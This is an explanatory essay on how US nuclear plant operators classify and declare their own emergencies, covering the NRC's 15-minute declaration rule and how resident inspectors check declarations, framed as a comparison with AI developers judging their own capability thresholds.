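# How US nuclear plants declare their own emergencies, how the NRC checks them, and what this implies for AI developers

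## Emergency classes and the people who use them

In the United States, the company that runs a nuclear power plant decides whether an emergency exists there and how serious it is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of civilian nuclear plants, licenses the company, approves its emergency plan and checks its decisions. The company, or licensee, first judges whether conditions at the plant match any on a list it drew up beforehand, a step called classification. If they do, the licensee makes a declaration, which formally puts an emergency class into effect and triggers the duties to notify state, county and federal authorities.

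This arrangement can be called "self-classification" because the organization that runs the hazardous operation also classifies and declares its own emergencies. Developers of advanced AI are in a similar position when they decide whether one of their models has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that they defined in advance and for which they promised stronger safeguards.

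### The four classes

The present scheme dates from the aftermath of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. It has four emergency classes. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* page defines each by the effects an event has or could have, the response it calls for, and the release of radioactive material to expect. The definitions compare releases with the Environmental Protection Agency's protective action guides, which are radiation doses at which the authorities should consider sheltering people or moving them away.

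The examples below come from *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), generic guidance that many plants adapt. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote it. The "protected area" is the part of the site inside the security fence.

| Emergency class | State of the plant | Release to expect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be slipping, or there is a security threat | None that needs a response off the site, unless safety systems degrade further | A tornado touches down in the protected area |
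| Alert | Safety has dropped substantially, or could | At most a small fraction of the guide doses | Staff abandon the control room and run the plant from backup panels |
| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have suffered major failures, or probably will | Below the guide doses beyond the site boundary | Attackers get inside the protected area |
| General Emergency | Serious core damage is happening or imminent and containment may fail, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Above the guide doses beyond the immediate site | Attackers hold so much of the plant that staff can no longer cool the reactor |

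A declaration is useful because it prompts people to act. An Unusual Event brings the plant's own staff to readiness. An Alert makes emergency personnel available and gives outside authorities current information about the plant. In a Site Area Emergency, staff fill the response centres, radiation-monitoring teams go out, and the people who would run an evacuation of the nearby area take up their posts. A General Emergency triggers predetermined measures to protect the public. A licensee that picks too low a class therefore leaves other people less time to prepare. Picking too high a class can also do harm because, as NEI points out, people can be hurt in an evacuation.

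Most declarations are at the bottom of the scale. The Union of Concerned Scientists' post *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* counts 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts in 2013, with nothing more serious. NEI's fact sheet *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* reports no General Emergency since the criteria were introduced. The evidence on how licensees declare therefore comes mostly from minor events, where a wrong call does little damage and the person declaring is probably under far less pressure than they would be if the core were melting.

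### Emergency action levels

The definitions of the classes are too loose to use in a control room. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether a given fault amounts to an "actual or potential substantial degradation of the level of safety". Each licensee therefore writes down emergency action levels for its plant in advance. These are conditions that staff can observe, and when the plant meets one, they must declare the emergency class assigned to it.

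Pressurised water carries heat away from the reactor core, and a leak of this coolant can be the start of something worse. In NEI's generic scheme, for example, a leak of more than 25 gallons per minute to somewhere outside the containment building is an Unusual Event if it lasts 15 minutes or longer. The threshold can be lower for leakage that staff cannot trace to a source, because this is more worrying. It is 10 gallons per minute or the limit in the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits that come with its licence), whichever is higher. NEI chose these rates because control-room staff can usually see them on their normal instruments, whereas smaller leaks take slow calculations to establish. The 15 minutes give staff a chance to close off the leak, but they should declare the event as soon as they can tell that the leak will probably last longer than that.

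Other levels depend on an event that somebody observes. A fire in one of the plant's listed rooms becomes an Unusual Event if the crew has not put it out within 15 minutes, a delay that excludes minor fires such as a smouldering waste-paper basket. Under NEI's guidance, if several alarms go off, the clock starts when they arrive and does not restart when somebody confirms the fire, so staff cannot gain time by confirming it late. A single alarm with nothing to back it up may only be a faulty detector, so staff get 30 minutes to find out. If they still do not know by then, they must assume that the fire is real and declare an Unusual Event. Outside the listed rooms, a fire in the protected area counts if it burns for an hour, or if the plant needs the local fire department's help to put it out.

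Some levels form a ladder. A running plant's safety systems depend on alternating current, and NEI's levels follow the loss of supply step by step:

- losing every outside source for 15 minutes is an Unusual Event;
- having only one source left, outside or on site, for 15 minutes is an Alert;
- losing all of them for 15 minutes is a Site Area Emergency;
- a prolonged loss of all of them is a General Emergency, and a plant can set the duration from an analysis of how long it could cope without power.

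Plants also classify emergencies by the state of the three barriers that keep radioactive material in the core from escaping: the metal cladding around the fuel, then the coolant system, then the containment building. A plant declares an Alert if the cladding or the coolant system is lost or in danger of being lost. It declares a Site Area Emergency if any two barriers are lost or in danger, and a General Emergency if two are lost and the third is lost or in danger.

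Some levels depend on judgement as well as instrument readings. Each class has a catch-all level, which lets the person in charge declare when conditions fit the definition of the class but no specific level covers them. Some of the specific levels also require judgement. After staff abandon the control room, somebody has to decide whether they have control of the reactor from the backup panels. If gas is keeping people out of a room they may need to enter, staff judge whether it is thick enough to matter and don't have to take an air sample. NEI also wants every classification to be based on valid indications, so staff may check that an instrument is working before they act on its reading. A scheme probably couldn't work without provisions like these, but someone reluctant to declare an emergency could use them to delay or avoid doing so.

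### Who declares and who acts on it

The shift manager in the control room is the first person with authority to declare an emergency. According to the NRC's *Emergency Action Levels*, a chapter of a training manual, the shift manager declares the emergency within 15 minutes of the first indications and notifies the authorities outside the plant. NEI warns that control-room staff may have other critical tasks in those minutes and will probably have little help classifying the emergency.

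Relief comes from the licensee's emergency organisation. The Technical Support Center starts up at an Unusual Event or an Alert and draws its staff from operations, engineering, maintenance, radiation protection and security. Once fully staffed, it takes over any further classification and notification. The Emergency Operations Facility, which starts up at an Alert or a Site Area Emergency and may be off site, later takes over both tasks. NEI calls the person who makes the classification in either centre the Emergency Director. A third centre, the Operations Support Center, has skilled workers who carry out repairs, and it does not classify emergencies. In a serious accident, the authority to classify and notify can therefore move twice, each time to people with more advisers and more attention to spare, but it stays inside the company.

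Plant staff evaluate the conditions and recommend how to protect the public, and state and local governments decide what to do, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Facility Response* page. In a General Emergency, the licensee must send state and county authorities a recommendation, for instance that people in part of the zone extending about 10 miles around the plant should stay indoors or leave. Early on, these officials probably know little about the reactor beyond what the licensee has told them, so a late or mistaken classification at the plant can lead to a late or mistaken evacuation.

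The NRC is notified of the declaration through its Headquarters Operations Center, which is staffed around the clock. It also has resident inspectors, who work permanently at the plant. Depending on the apparent severity of the event, the agency can monitor it from the regional office, activate its own response organisation under a team of executives, or expand that organisation, with the NRC's chairman in the lead and a team on its way to the site. The plant remains responsible for classifying the emergency throughout, even when the NRC learns of the danger first. For example, if there is a threat of attack by a large aircraft less than 30 minutes from a plant, the NRC passes on the warning and the plant declares an Alert.

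### Writing, applying and checking

Writing the thresholds, applying them to an event, and checking that they were applied correctly are three different jobs, though they are easy to confuse.

The industry writes most of the emergency action levels, under the NRC's supervision. The NRC defines the four classes. It also requires every operating plant to have a scheme of action levels in its emergency plan, as its *Emergency Action Level Development* page sets out. NEI supplies the generic levels. Four of the five people who prepared the 2012 edition worked for companies that ran nuclear plants, including Exelon and Entergy. The NRC endorsed that edition, and each licensee then adds the details specific to its plant, such as which rooms belong on the fire list and which instrument shows a leak. The NRC reviews the finished scheme before the plant may use it. NEI advises licensees to stay close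 to the generic wording, partly because that shortens the review.

For later changes short of a new scheme, the licensee itself evaluates whether the change would make the emergency plan less effective. If it would, the licensee asks the NRC for approval. Otherwise, it goes ahead with the change. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, would limit that evaluation to the parts of the plan that matter most for risk, which would still include classification.

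The wording of a level can determine whether a plant declares an emergency. NEI's level for earthquakes relies on a seismic instrument that staff can read in the control room. Plants without one may use a substitute level, which is met when staff feel the shaking and the shift manager or Emergency Director confirms the earthquake by whatever means seem appropriate. NEI accepts that, as a result, one plant may declare an Unusual Event while another, shaken just as hard, does not, even though both followed their own levels correctly. A check that only compares a declaration with the written level would pass both plants. It would also pass a licensee that correctly applied a badly written level.

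The licensee is solely responsible for applying the levels. Its staff compare what they observe with the levels, identify every level the plant has met, and declare the highest corresponding class. Two Alerts do not add up to a Site Area Emergency. Staff declare an event even if it is already over, as a brief earthquake would be. Nobody outside the company has to agree before the declaration takes effect. This saves time in an emergency, but it also means that a wrong classification can take effect without an outside check.

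The NRC checks the plant's emergency decisions through its resident inspectors, a data link to the plant's computers and reviews after the event. Verification means any check by someone other than the declarer. It has to cover failures to declare as well as declarations, because the worst failure may be an emergency that nobody declared. The NRC approves the scheme beforehand, but that approval establishes only that the levels are acceptable, not that a tired shift manager with a doubtful reading will act on them.

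That shift manager and every Emergency Director who takes over later work for the company that faces the consequences of a declaration. What keeps their declarations honest and prompt?

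## The licensee's duty to declare, and why it falls on the operator

Licensees declare emergencies partly because the law leaves them little choice. Once a plant has met an emergency action level, the licensee must declare, whether or not it thinks a declaration would be wise. Federal regulations set time limits for making the declaration and for notifying the authorities.

### The duty and its deadlines

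The duty comes from three provisions in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. One of them, section 50.47(b)(4) (*Emergency plans*), is among 16 standards for emergency plans. It requires the licensee to use a standard scheme of emergency classes and action levels. It also requires state and local plans to rely on the licensee's information when officials choose the minimum first steps to protect the public. The NRC checks for that reliance before it grants an operating licence.

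Appendix E to Part 50 sets the first two time limits. Under the current eCFR text, a licensee must maintain the capability to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after plant operators have indications that conditions exceed an action level. It must declare promptly once it has identified the right class, and it must be able to notify state and local agencies within 15 minutes of declaring.

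Section 50.72 in the eCFR, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, requires the licensee to call the NRC's operations centre immediately after notifying the state or local agencies, and no later than one hour after declaring an emergency. The officials who may have to evacuate a county therefore hear before the NRC does. For an Alert or higher, the licensee must also activate the Emergency Response Data System (ERDS), a data link to the NRC, within an hour of declaring.

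After the first call, the licensee must immediately tell the NRC if the plant gets worse, the emergency class changes or the emergency ends. It must also report the results of its own assessments and any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". If the NRC requests it, the licensee must keep a line to the operations centre open throughout the event.

### When the first clock starts

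The NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) made the 15-minute limit for declaring an emergency binding and explained exactly when the 15 minutes begin.

The clock starts when an instrument reading, alarm, computer display or spoken report that corresponds to an action level becomes available to any "plant operator". The term here refers to individual staff, not the company, and covers anyone whose training and experience qualify them to judge whether the indication is valid and to compare it with the action levels. Chemists, radiation technicians, maintenance workers and security guards don't count, because their job is to report abnormal conditions to the control room and leave the assessment to others. If a guard sees smoke, the clock starts when the guard calls the control room.

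Staff must finish any check of a doubtful instrument within the 15 minutes. A few action levels depend on an analysis, such as a chemical sample test or a radiation dose calculation, and for these the 15 minutes start only when the result is available. The NRC expects licensees to be able to carry out such analyses "with a reasonable sense of urgency", but sets no time limit.

Some levels include a waiting time, such as the 15 minutes that a fire must burn. Staff assess the event during that time and declare as soon as it ends, so they do not get another 15 minutes for assessment. If they can already see that they won't fix the problem in time, the NRC encourages them to declare early but does not require it. NEI's stricter guidance is to declare early in that case.

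The 15-minute period ends when the licensee declares the emergency. Appendix E forbids licensees to treat it as a grace period for repairing the plant to avoid a declaration after an emergency action level has been exceeded. They may do urgent safety work before declaring, provided that the delay does not deny state and local authorities the chance to protect the public. The NRC added in its explanation of the rule that the cause of an acceptable delay should be something the licensee could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

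### Why the NRC made the time limit binding

The NRC had been asking for prompt declarations since at least 1985, when it wrote to licensees about two emergencies in which the declaration or the notification had come very late. In 1995 it told its own staff that 15 minutes was a reasonable goal. The industry later proposed a performance indicator that used the same figure, and the NRC adopted it, but none of these steps required licensees to meet the goal.

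Between 2000 and 2009, the NRC found 13 real events in which a licensee declared an emergency too late or not at all. If licensees faced about 32 emergencies a year, the number they declared in 2013, they failed in roughly 4 per cent of them, not counting any failures the NRC missed. The late declarations were for Unusual Events or Alerts, and nobody off the site needed protection, but the NRC worried that the same weaknesses could appear in a worse accident. Licensees were reporting high scores for classifying emergencies in drills during this time, so the drills had evidently not prevented the problem.

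Before deciding to amend its regulations, the NRC considered making no change, continuing to rely on the voluntary indicator, and writing more guidance. It rejected relying on the indicator because late declarations had happened despite it, and rejected more guidance because there was no binding time limit for guidance to explain.

The NRC's *Summary of Public Comments Received on Proposed Revisions* records objections to parts of the draft from both companies and campaigners. Entergy, which ran several nuclear plants, argued that there was too little evidence of a problem. The NRC replied that it had since evaluated two more cases, and that the number of cases was not the deciding factor. The causes included poor procedures, inadequate staffing and mistakes by the plants' emergency organisations, all of which a licensee can prevent.

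NEI and Entergy wanted longer deadlines for less serious events, though both accepted 15 minutes for the two highest classes. NEI proposed 30 minutes for an Unusual Event, arguing that nothing urgent depends on the declaration and that extra time would make it more accurate. Entergy suggested 30 minutes for an Unusual Event and 20 for an Alert. The NRC pointed out that staff don't know which class applies until they finish classifying the event, so the class can't determine how long they have to do it. An accident may also skip the lower classes and begin as an Alert or something worse.

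That reply is hard to rebut. The NRC also argued that a licensee's performance on Unusual Events predicts how it would perform in a serious accident, because the same people, procedures and training are involved. This seems less certain, because although weak procedures would show up in both, an Unusual Event gives little idea of how a shift manager would behave with the core at risk and the company's future in doubt.

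Speed matters because an accident can develop quickly. In the planning basis the NRC uses, a release can begin anywhere from half an hour to a day after the accident starts. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the licensee declares at minute 15 and the state and county hear at minute 30. Appendix E sets a design goal of about 15 more minutes for alerting the public, so the sirens sound at about minute 45. The NRC might not hear until minute 75. In the fastest accidents, the release could therefore begin before the sirens sounded, even if every organisation met its target.

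Other commenters worried about the 15-minute limit. NEI warned that it would lead to rushed and incorrect declarations. Pilgrim Watch, a Massachusetts citizens' group that usually disagreed with NEI, worried that it might distract staff from controlling the accident. The NRC answered that it was imposing a "capability criterion". A licensee must have the people, procedures and training to declare within 15 minutes, but missing the limit once for a good reason is not automatically a violation.

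Riverkeeper, an environmental group in New York, wanted a "performance criterion", which would have required every declaration to meet the time limit. The NRC refused because an inflexible limit could keep staff from work needed to stop the plant's condition from getting worse. The NRC is probably right about the control room, but its decision also lets a licensee that had no good reason for declaring late look for one afterwards, and an accident provides many possible reasons.

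The NRC was firmer about how the 15 minutes are measured. It rejected NEI's proposal to start them when the information reached shift supervision, because that would accept a potentially open-ended delay while the information moved up through the company. It also rejected a proposal to let each licensee's own procedure define the moment of declaration, since the procedure might not comply with the rule. The NRC accepted NEI's position on smaller points. For example, a shift manager who is on the phone to the fire brigade leader when a waiting time runs out may finish the call before declaring.

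The final rule took effect in December 2011. It excluded research reactors and other reactors that don't generate power, although the NRC recalled that when a tornado damaged a building housing such a reactor in 2008, it could have sent help sooner and with better information.

### An invented event, minute by minute

Suppose a tornado hits a nuclear power plant at two in the morning. The plant uses the generic action levels described earlier, under which a tornado inside the security fence is an Unusual Event and having only one source of alternating current left for 15 minutes is an Alert.

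| Time | What happens | Effect on the clocks |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | A security guard sees the tornado touch down inside the fence | None, because guards report conditions and do not assess them |
| 02:03 | The guard's call reaches the control room | The licensee has until 02:18 to declare an Unusual Event |
| 02:06 | Instruments show that one diesel generator is the only source of alternating current left | The plant will meet the Alert level at 02:21 unless staff restore another source |
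| 02:12 | The shift manager declares an Unusual Event | State and county must hear by 02:27, and the NRC straight after them and by 03:12 at the latest |
| 02:20 | Staff finish notifying the state and county, then call the NRC | The licensee has met both notification deadlines |
| 02:21 | The diesel generator is still the only source, and the shift manager declares an Alert | State and county must hear by 02:36. The licensee must report the change of class to the NRC immediately and switch on ERDS by 03:21 |
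| 02:50 | Staff reconnect an outside power line | The Alert stays in force until the licensee ends it, which it must also report immediately |

This licensee has done everything on time. If the story were slightly different, it could be hard to tell a slow but honest operator from a reluctant one.

The guard's call took three minutes. If the guard had first gone to look at the damage, or if company practice had been to call the security office before the control room, the clock would have started later and the control-room log would have looked just as good. A guard might check the damage first only to be thorough, but a company could also have calls go to security first because it preferred not to hear bad news quickly.

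The shift manager then took nine minutes to declare, and could have taken until 02:18 without breaking the rule. The rule allows that time whether a manager is honestly checking that the tornado touched down inside the fence or is reluctant to declare and hoping for a different answer.

Between 02:06 and 02:21, staff are free to work on restoring a second source of power. If they succeed at 02:20, the plant never meets the Alert level, and they have not evaded a declaration. If they succeed at 02:23, they must still declare an Alert. A shift manager who has not declared by 02:23 could be finishing an important phone call, which the rule allows, or waiting to see whether the electricians restore the second source, which it forbids.

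Suppose the shift manager declares the Alert at 02:45 and says the crew was busy keeping the last diesel generator running. The NRC chose a capability criterion with reasons like this in mind. Testing the explanation would require finding out whether the work really needed the shift manager, and whether one more person on shift would have avoided the delay. Appendix E narrows the excuse a little by requiring a detailed analysis showing that people with emergency duties have no other tasks that would stop them from doing those duties on time. But a company can also be understaffed without meaning to delay declarations, so the analysis is a check on competence more than on motive.

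Both cases in each pair have the same times in the log, so telling them apart requires evidence of what people knew and why they waited.

### The argument for operator declaration

The usual reasons for giving this job to the operator are that it sees the readings first, it knows the plant, somebody has to act within minutes, and it carries the legal responsibility. All four are broadly true, but they support less than they appear to.

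A plant's instruments send their readings to its own control room. The NRC receives readings through ERDS only after the licensee turns on the link, which is required only at an Alert or above. The licensee therefore sees the readings first, partly because of how the NRC designed the link. A regulator with a permanent feed would see many of the same numbers at about the same time. The duty to declare also doesn't always fall on whoever has the information first. When the NRC learns of a threatening aircraft before the plant does, the licensee still makes the declaration.

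A better reason is that the operator knows the plant. No two plants have quite the same instruments, and in its *Emergency Response Data System* guide the NRC asks each licensee for background on every reading it sends, so that the agency's experts can interpret it. An outsider who didn't know the plant could easily mistake a faulty gauge for a falling water level. But action levels are written in advance so that staff can classify an emergency by comparing an observation with a list. The NRC defended the 15-minute goal by saying that the schemes were mature enough for staff to classify quickly once they knew the plant's condition. It matters less who does the comparing when the list is good. Knowing the plant matters most for the levels that call for judgement, which are also the levels where an operator reluctant to declare has the most discretion.

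The need for speed is the hardest point to dispute. A release is possible after half an hour, so a plant that had to explain the situation to the NRC and wait for permission could use up most of the warning time. US law already lets people at the plant make comparable decisions. In an emergency, a licensee may depart from its licence conditions. According to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart from a License Condition or Technical Specification*, this needs only the approval of a licensed senior operator, who is one of the control-room staff. The licensee tells the NRC within an hour.

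But the need for speed only explains why the operator must be able to declare without asking anyone, not why nobody else should be able to. If the NRC or a state official could also declare a plant emergency, and the first declaration counted, nobody would have to wait. This arrangement would have other problems, such as false alarms from people who had misread the data or two declarations of different classes, but those problems are unrelated to the deadline.

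Legal responsibility is a partly circular reason, because the operator is responsible for declaring only in the sense that the regulations say so. But there is a sensible idea behind it. The NRC says, in describing its incident response, that the licensee has the primary duty to make the plant safe. If the regulator shared the duty to declare, a hesitant shift manager could wait for the regulator to go first, and after a disaster each could blame the other. With a single declarer, it is clear who failed, as long as someone can later establish that there was a failure.

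One objection is that the operator, though best informed, also has the greatest stake in the decision. A declaration brings scrutiny and cost to the company, and the people making it know that. The four reasons do not answer this objection, because they all concern the operator's ability to classify an emergency, not its willingness to declare one.

The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the operator will usually declare when it should, either because the action levels leave it little choice or because it expects to be caught if it doesn't. The late declarations from 2000 to 2009 don't settle this. The NRC attributed them to procedures, staffing and error, which suggests the delays were unintentional. But an operator that was reluctant to declare would be unlikely to admit it, and error is a more comfortable explanation for everyone involved. The defensible conclusion is that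 the operator should make the first declaration and that others need an independent way to check it.

### What the NRC can do if it disagrees

After Three Mile Island, the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency's primary role in an accident was to monitor the licensee and ensure that the licensee makes appropriate recommendations for protecting people off the site, according to the NRC's guide to ERDS. The agency would also help the licensee with technical analysis and logistics, advise state and local authorities, and keep other federal agencies and the media informed.

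The commissioners thus emphasised advice about sheltering and evacuation rather than checking the emergency class. This choice also fits the division of labour, because if the NRC ran the response itself, it would have to take over a job from the licensee or from state and local governments.

In its monitoring role, the NRC can still respond in several ways to a classification it thinks is wrong. The mildest is to ask about it. The licensee has to report its assessments as it makes them, and with a line open the NRC can ask why a plant with two damaged barriers is still at an Alert. The shift manager is free to answer and change nothing, but a question from the regulator during an accident probably has considerable influence.

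The agency can also recommend a different course. The NRC's *Incident Response Plan* directs staff to assess the plant's condition independently and to verify that the licensee's priorities and actions serve public health and safety. The NRC can take its opinion to the state too, because its role includes confirming the licensee's recommendations to offsite authorities. If it declined to confirm one, state officials would have a second expert opinion and could order an evacuation without waiting for the licensee to change the emergency class. This may be the agency's most useful power, because it does not depend on the licensee's agreement.

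Finally, the plan allows the NRC to direct the licensee's on-site response by formal order in "limited, rare circumstances". The agency's chair holds this authority and, the NRC says, may use it if necessary to protect public health and safety. When the Department of Homeland Security leads the wider federal response, the NRC remains the primary federal authority for the site, according to the NRC's *Incident Response* (2023).

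Under an NRC directive (NRC, 2005), the agency's chair can also "declare an emergency", but this is separate from the licensee's declaration. The power comes from a 1980 reorganisation of the agency, which lets the chair exercise the NRC's emergency functions without first assembling a majority of the commissioners. The chair's declaration does not put one of the four emergency classes into effect under the plant's own plan. When the NRC (2023) revised the directive, it stated that the revision did not change anyone's authority.

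The chair's power to direct the response seems to include ordering a licensee to declare a General Emergency. That would be an odd use of the power, because the chair could warn the state directly in less time than it takes to draft and serve an order. The power probably matters more for actions inside the plant, for instance if a licensee were unwilling to take a step that would save the core but ruin the reactor.

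Everything on this list depends on the NRC knowing that something is wrong. The one-hour notice and the ERDS link both follow a declaration, so a licensee that doesn't declare triggers neither. The NRC could well learn of an undeclared emergency from other required reports, but hours late, and only if the licensee was candid about the underlying event. Under section 50.72, a licensee has four hours to report most unplanned automatic shutdowns of a running reactor, or an event about which it plans a news release, and eight hours to report that the plant or its main safety barriers are seriously degraded.

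### Self-classification, self-regulation and voluntary reporting

Self-classification is narrower than self-regulation, in which an industry makes and polices its own rules. During an event, the licensee decides for itself whether the plant has met an action level. The nuclear industry writes most of those levels, but it needs the NRC's approval for them. Appendix E also requires the licensee to discuss the initial levels with state and local authorities, get their agreement, and review the levels with them every year. Federal law sets the deadlines, and the NRC enforces them.

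The duty to declare also differs from voluntary self-reporting, because a licensee that knowingly stays silent about an emergency violates NRC regulations, while a company that reports voluntarily can stop without breaking any law. The same companies classified their own emergencies before and after the 2011 rule, but the rule changed the 15-minute limit from a target to a legal requirement.

The effect of a legal duty to declare depends on whether people outside the company can discover an undeclared emergency. If they never could, declaring would in practice be close to voluntary.

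### The rule proposed in July 2026

The NRC is considering changes to how plants plan for emergencies. Large plants currently follow the 16 standards and Appendix E. Small modular reactors, reactors that use something other than ordinary water as a coolant, and certain facilities that don't produce power can instead use a performance-based alternative, Section 50.160, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52, Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*. Under this alternative, a licensee must show that it can carry out the necessary tasks, but has more freedom over how.

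The proposed rule (docket NRC-2025-0975) would open performance-based planning to every type of reactor. The NRC (2026) announced on 1 July that the rule would also let licensees size their emergency planning zones to suit the facility's design. Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, said the wider package of reforms "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

Nothing in the announcement would stop the licensee from making the decision to declare, and the proposal still treats classification as one of the parts of an emergency plan that matter most for risk. The requirement to notify the NRC within one hour also seems likely to remain. It applies to any emergency class in a licensee's approved plan, whichever route the plan follows, and *10 C.F.R. § 53.1630* repeats it for reactors licensed under Part 53, a newer set of regulations.

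The 15-minute limits are less secure because they are in Appendix E. A large plant that switched to the performance-based route would be governed by section 50.160 instead, and its deadline for declaring could depend on what the NRC accepted in its individual plan. That would be a partial return to the position before 2011, when the 15 minutes were an expectation rather than a rule.

Smaller planning zones could also change who depends on the declaration. Under the current eCFR text, the standards for state and local plans do not apply where the main planning zone ends at the site boundary. A plant with a zone that small would still have to classify its emergencies, but no county would need a dedicated plan that relied on the classification.

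The rule announced in July 2026 was a proposal, open for public comment for 45 days after its publication in the Federal Register, so it did not change any licensee's obligations. The time limits described here will change only if the NRC adopts a final rule that changes them, and only for plants that the new provisions cover.

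## Resident inspectors and what they can check during an event

The NRC learns most of what it knows about an emergency after the licensee has declared one. Resident inspectors are the main exception because they work at the plant and can notice an emergency that the licensee has not declared.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a trial of on-site inspectors in 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977. The programme grew faster after the accident at Three Mile Island two years later, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors. The NRC has generally assigned two to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. In December 2022 it had about 150 resident inspectors, including some at nuclear fuel plants and construction sites.

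### A normal week

The inspectors live near the plant and have offices on site. According to the NRC, they keep regular business hours and come in on nights, weekends and holidays as needed. A typical day starts in the control room, where staff describe the state of the plant. The inspector then attends the licensee's planning meeting and reports to the NRC's regional office. After that, the work varies and can include reading the operators' log, watching tests and repairs, walking through parts of the plant, and checking whether the licensee is fixing the problems it has recorded.

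Resident inspectors also ask plant workers about safety concerns, and workers can bring them allegations. If a shift manager ignored an emergency action level, the other people on shift might be the only ones who knew, and telling a resident inspector would be one of their easiest ways to report it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the NRC its authority to inspect. Under NRC guidance, licensees should expect inspectors to enter the control room unannounced, so staff have little chance to prepare.

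### Following up an event

Inspectors follow up on events using the NRC's *Follow-up of Events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2025), Inspection Procedure 71153, whose current version took effect on 3 September 2025. They can start the procedure after a call from the licensee, after finding a fault themselves, or when they suspect that the licensee has failed to notify the NRC. Inspectors can therefore catch an undeclared emergency, but only if they notice something wrong.

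The inspector starts with a checklist, which also comes as a wallet card. The version for pressurised-water reactors has 12 items, mostly about the physical state of the plant, such as reactor power, coolant pressure, electrical supply and the means of removing heat. For each item, the inspector notes the condition, how staff are controlling it and whether it is normal. If it is abnormal, the inspector also notes what staff are doing about it and which procedure they are using.

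One of the 12 items is whether any emergency action levels are "declared or imminent", and when they began and ended. This wording doesn't cover a level that the plant has met but the licensee has neither declared nor mentioned. An inspector who only wrote down the shift manager's answer would miss such a level. To catch it, the inspector has to compare the other items on the list with the plant's action levels.

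The NRC expects that an inspector at the plant can usually collect and verify all this in less than 15 minutes. The licensee also has 15 minutes to declare an emergency, so an inspector who reaches the control room promptly could know enough to question the classification at about the time it is due.

The inspector uses a second list to check the three barriers around the fuel, any safety equipment that has failed, the licensee's priorities, and whether the licensee has notified the state, the county and the NRC. The inspector also considers which action level the plant might meet next. For example, a plant with only one source of alternating current left would meet the next level if it lost that source.

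Inspectors must check enough themselves to form an independent view of the plant's condition. They can walk along the control boards, read the alarms, gauges and switch positions, and watch how the operators perform. This protects against a misleading account from the shift manager, but less so against a faulty gauge, because the inspector and the operators are reading the same one.

The inspector then checks the declaration directly, confirming that the licensee "properly classified the event" under its action-level procedures and notified everyone on time. The NRC's checklist puts this among the tasks for after the transient, the sudden change in the plant's operation that started the event. By then the inspector can collect alarm printouts and event-recorder data, read the logs, interview operators independently, and work out the order of events.

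This evidence is much better than anything available in the first few minutes, but it comes too late to help a county that should already have started an evacuation. A resident inspector can raise a wrong classification earlier but has no power to change it. The inspector can only try to persuade plant staff or call the NRC managers who can use the agency's wider powers. The inspector's account also helps those managers decide whether to send a larger investigation team.

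### Conduct in the control room

An inspector who distracts operators during an accident could make it worse, so the NRC limits what its inspectors may do. Its detailed guidance covers events in which the agency has not activated its own emergency response plan, but the rules on where to stand and on not interrupting operators apply in every emergency.

Usually only one inspector should be in the control room. The senior resident, or acting senior resident, directs any other inspectors. The inspector should stand out of the operators' way, preferably outside the restricted area around the controls. Entering that area may require permission from a control-room operator, and an inspector must never demand entry. If staff refuse and the inspector thinks access is necessary, the inspector asks the licensee's management for it and tells NRC management.

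Inspectors must not interrupt or question operators who are responding to an event, or break into their conversations with supervisors. They save non-urgent questions for later, and they take urgent safety concerns quickly and quietly to the shift supervisor or the emergency response manager when this will not disturb the work. They may interrupt an operator if they believe the operator's actions could endanger the plant or the people in it.

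A missed declaration doesn't clearly fall under that exception, because it mainly endangers people outside the plant and consists of something the operator has not done. An inspector who noticed one would probably have to wait for a pause and speak to the shift supervisor. That should be enough if the supervisor has lost track of the time, and the NRC acknowledges that licensees listen carefully to inspectors and may take even a side remark as an order. A supervisor who is stalling could use the need to wait for a pause to delay the inspector, but the inspector can leave the room and telephone the NRC regional office.

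### When no inspector is on site

If no inspector is immediately available at the plant, the Headquarters Operations Officer takes over the initial follow-up until regional staff can respond. The officer works in the NRC's operations centre and can go through the first checklist by telephone.

The checklist works less well this way because the officer cannot see the control boards and has to rely on the licensee's description. At an Unusual Event, the data link may still be off, so the officer may have nothing to check that description against.

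NRC managers can also ask for a conference call. The NRC tells the licensee which topics it wants to discuss, but the licensee chooses who takes part and can delay the call if it would interfere with the response. This is sensible when the people who know most are busy with the reactor, but a company reluctant to declare an emergency could also use it to keep its most candid staff off the call.

### Three cases

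How much of a check the residents provide depends on when an event happens and how visible it is.

Suppose that at ten on a Tuesday morning a plant loses all its outside power lines, the reactor shuts down automatically and the diesel generators start. Under the generic action levels, this becomes an Unusual Event after 15 minutes. A resident inspector can be in the control room within a few minutes and see from the control boards that the lines have no power. If 10:15 passes without a declaration, the inspector knows that the plant has met the action level and that the licensee has not declared the event. The licensee would find it very hard to get away with not declaring, and an honest shift manager who had lost track of time would probably welcome a reminder from the inspector.

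But a 40-hour week covers about a quarter of the hours in which a plant can have an emergency. Suppose instead that a fire starts at three in the morning in one of the plant's listed rooms. If it burns for 15 minutes and the licensee declares an Unusual Event, the Headquarters Operations Officer starts asking questions.

If the log shows that the crew put the fire out in 13 minutes, the licensee has no emergency to declare. The fire may really have taken 18 minutes, with nobody from the NRC there to see it. A resident might read about the fire in the log later that morning, visit the room, collect the alarm printouts and interview members of the fire crew separately. The printouts should show when the alarm went off. Evidence of when the fire went out probably depends on radio messages and people's memories, so a log entry that was false by a few minutes might go undetected unless the witnesses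 disagreed. The inspection would still be worth doing, because a crew that expects such interviews has a reason to write down the true time.

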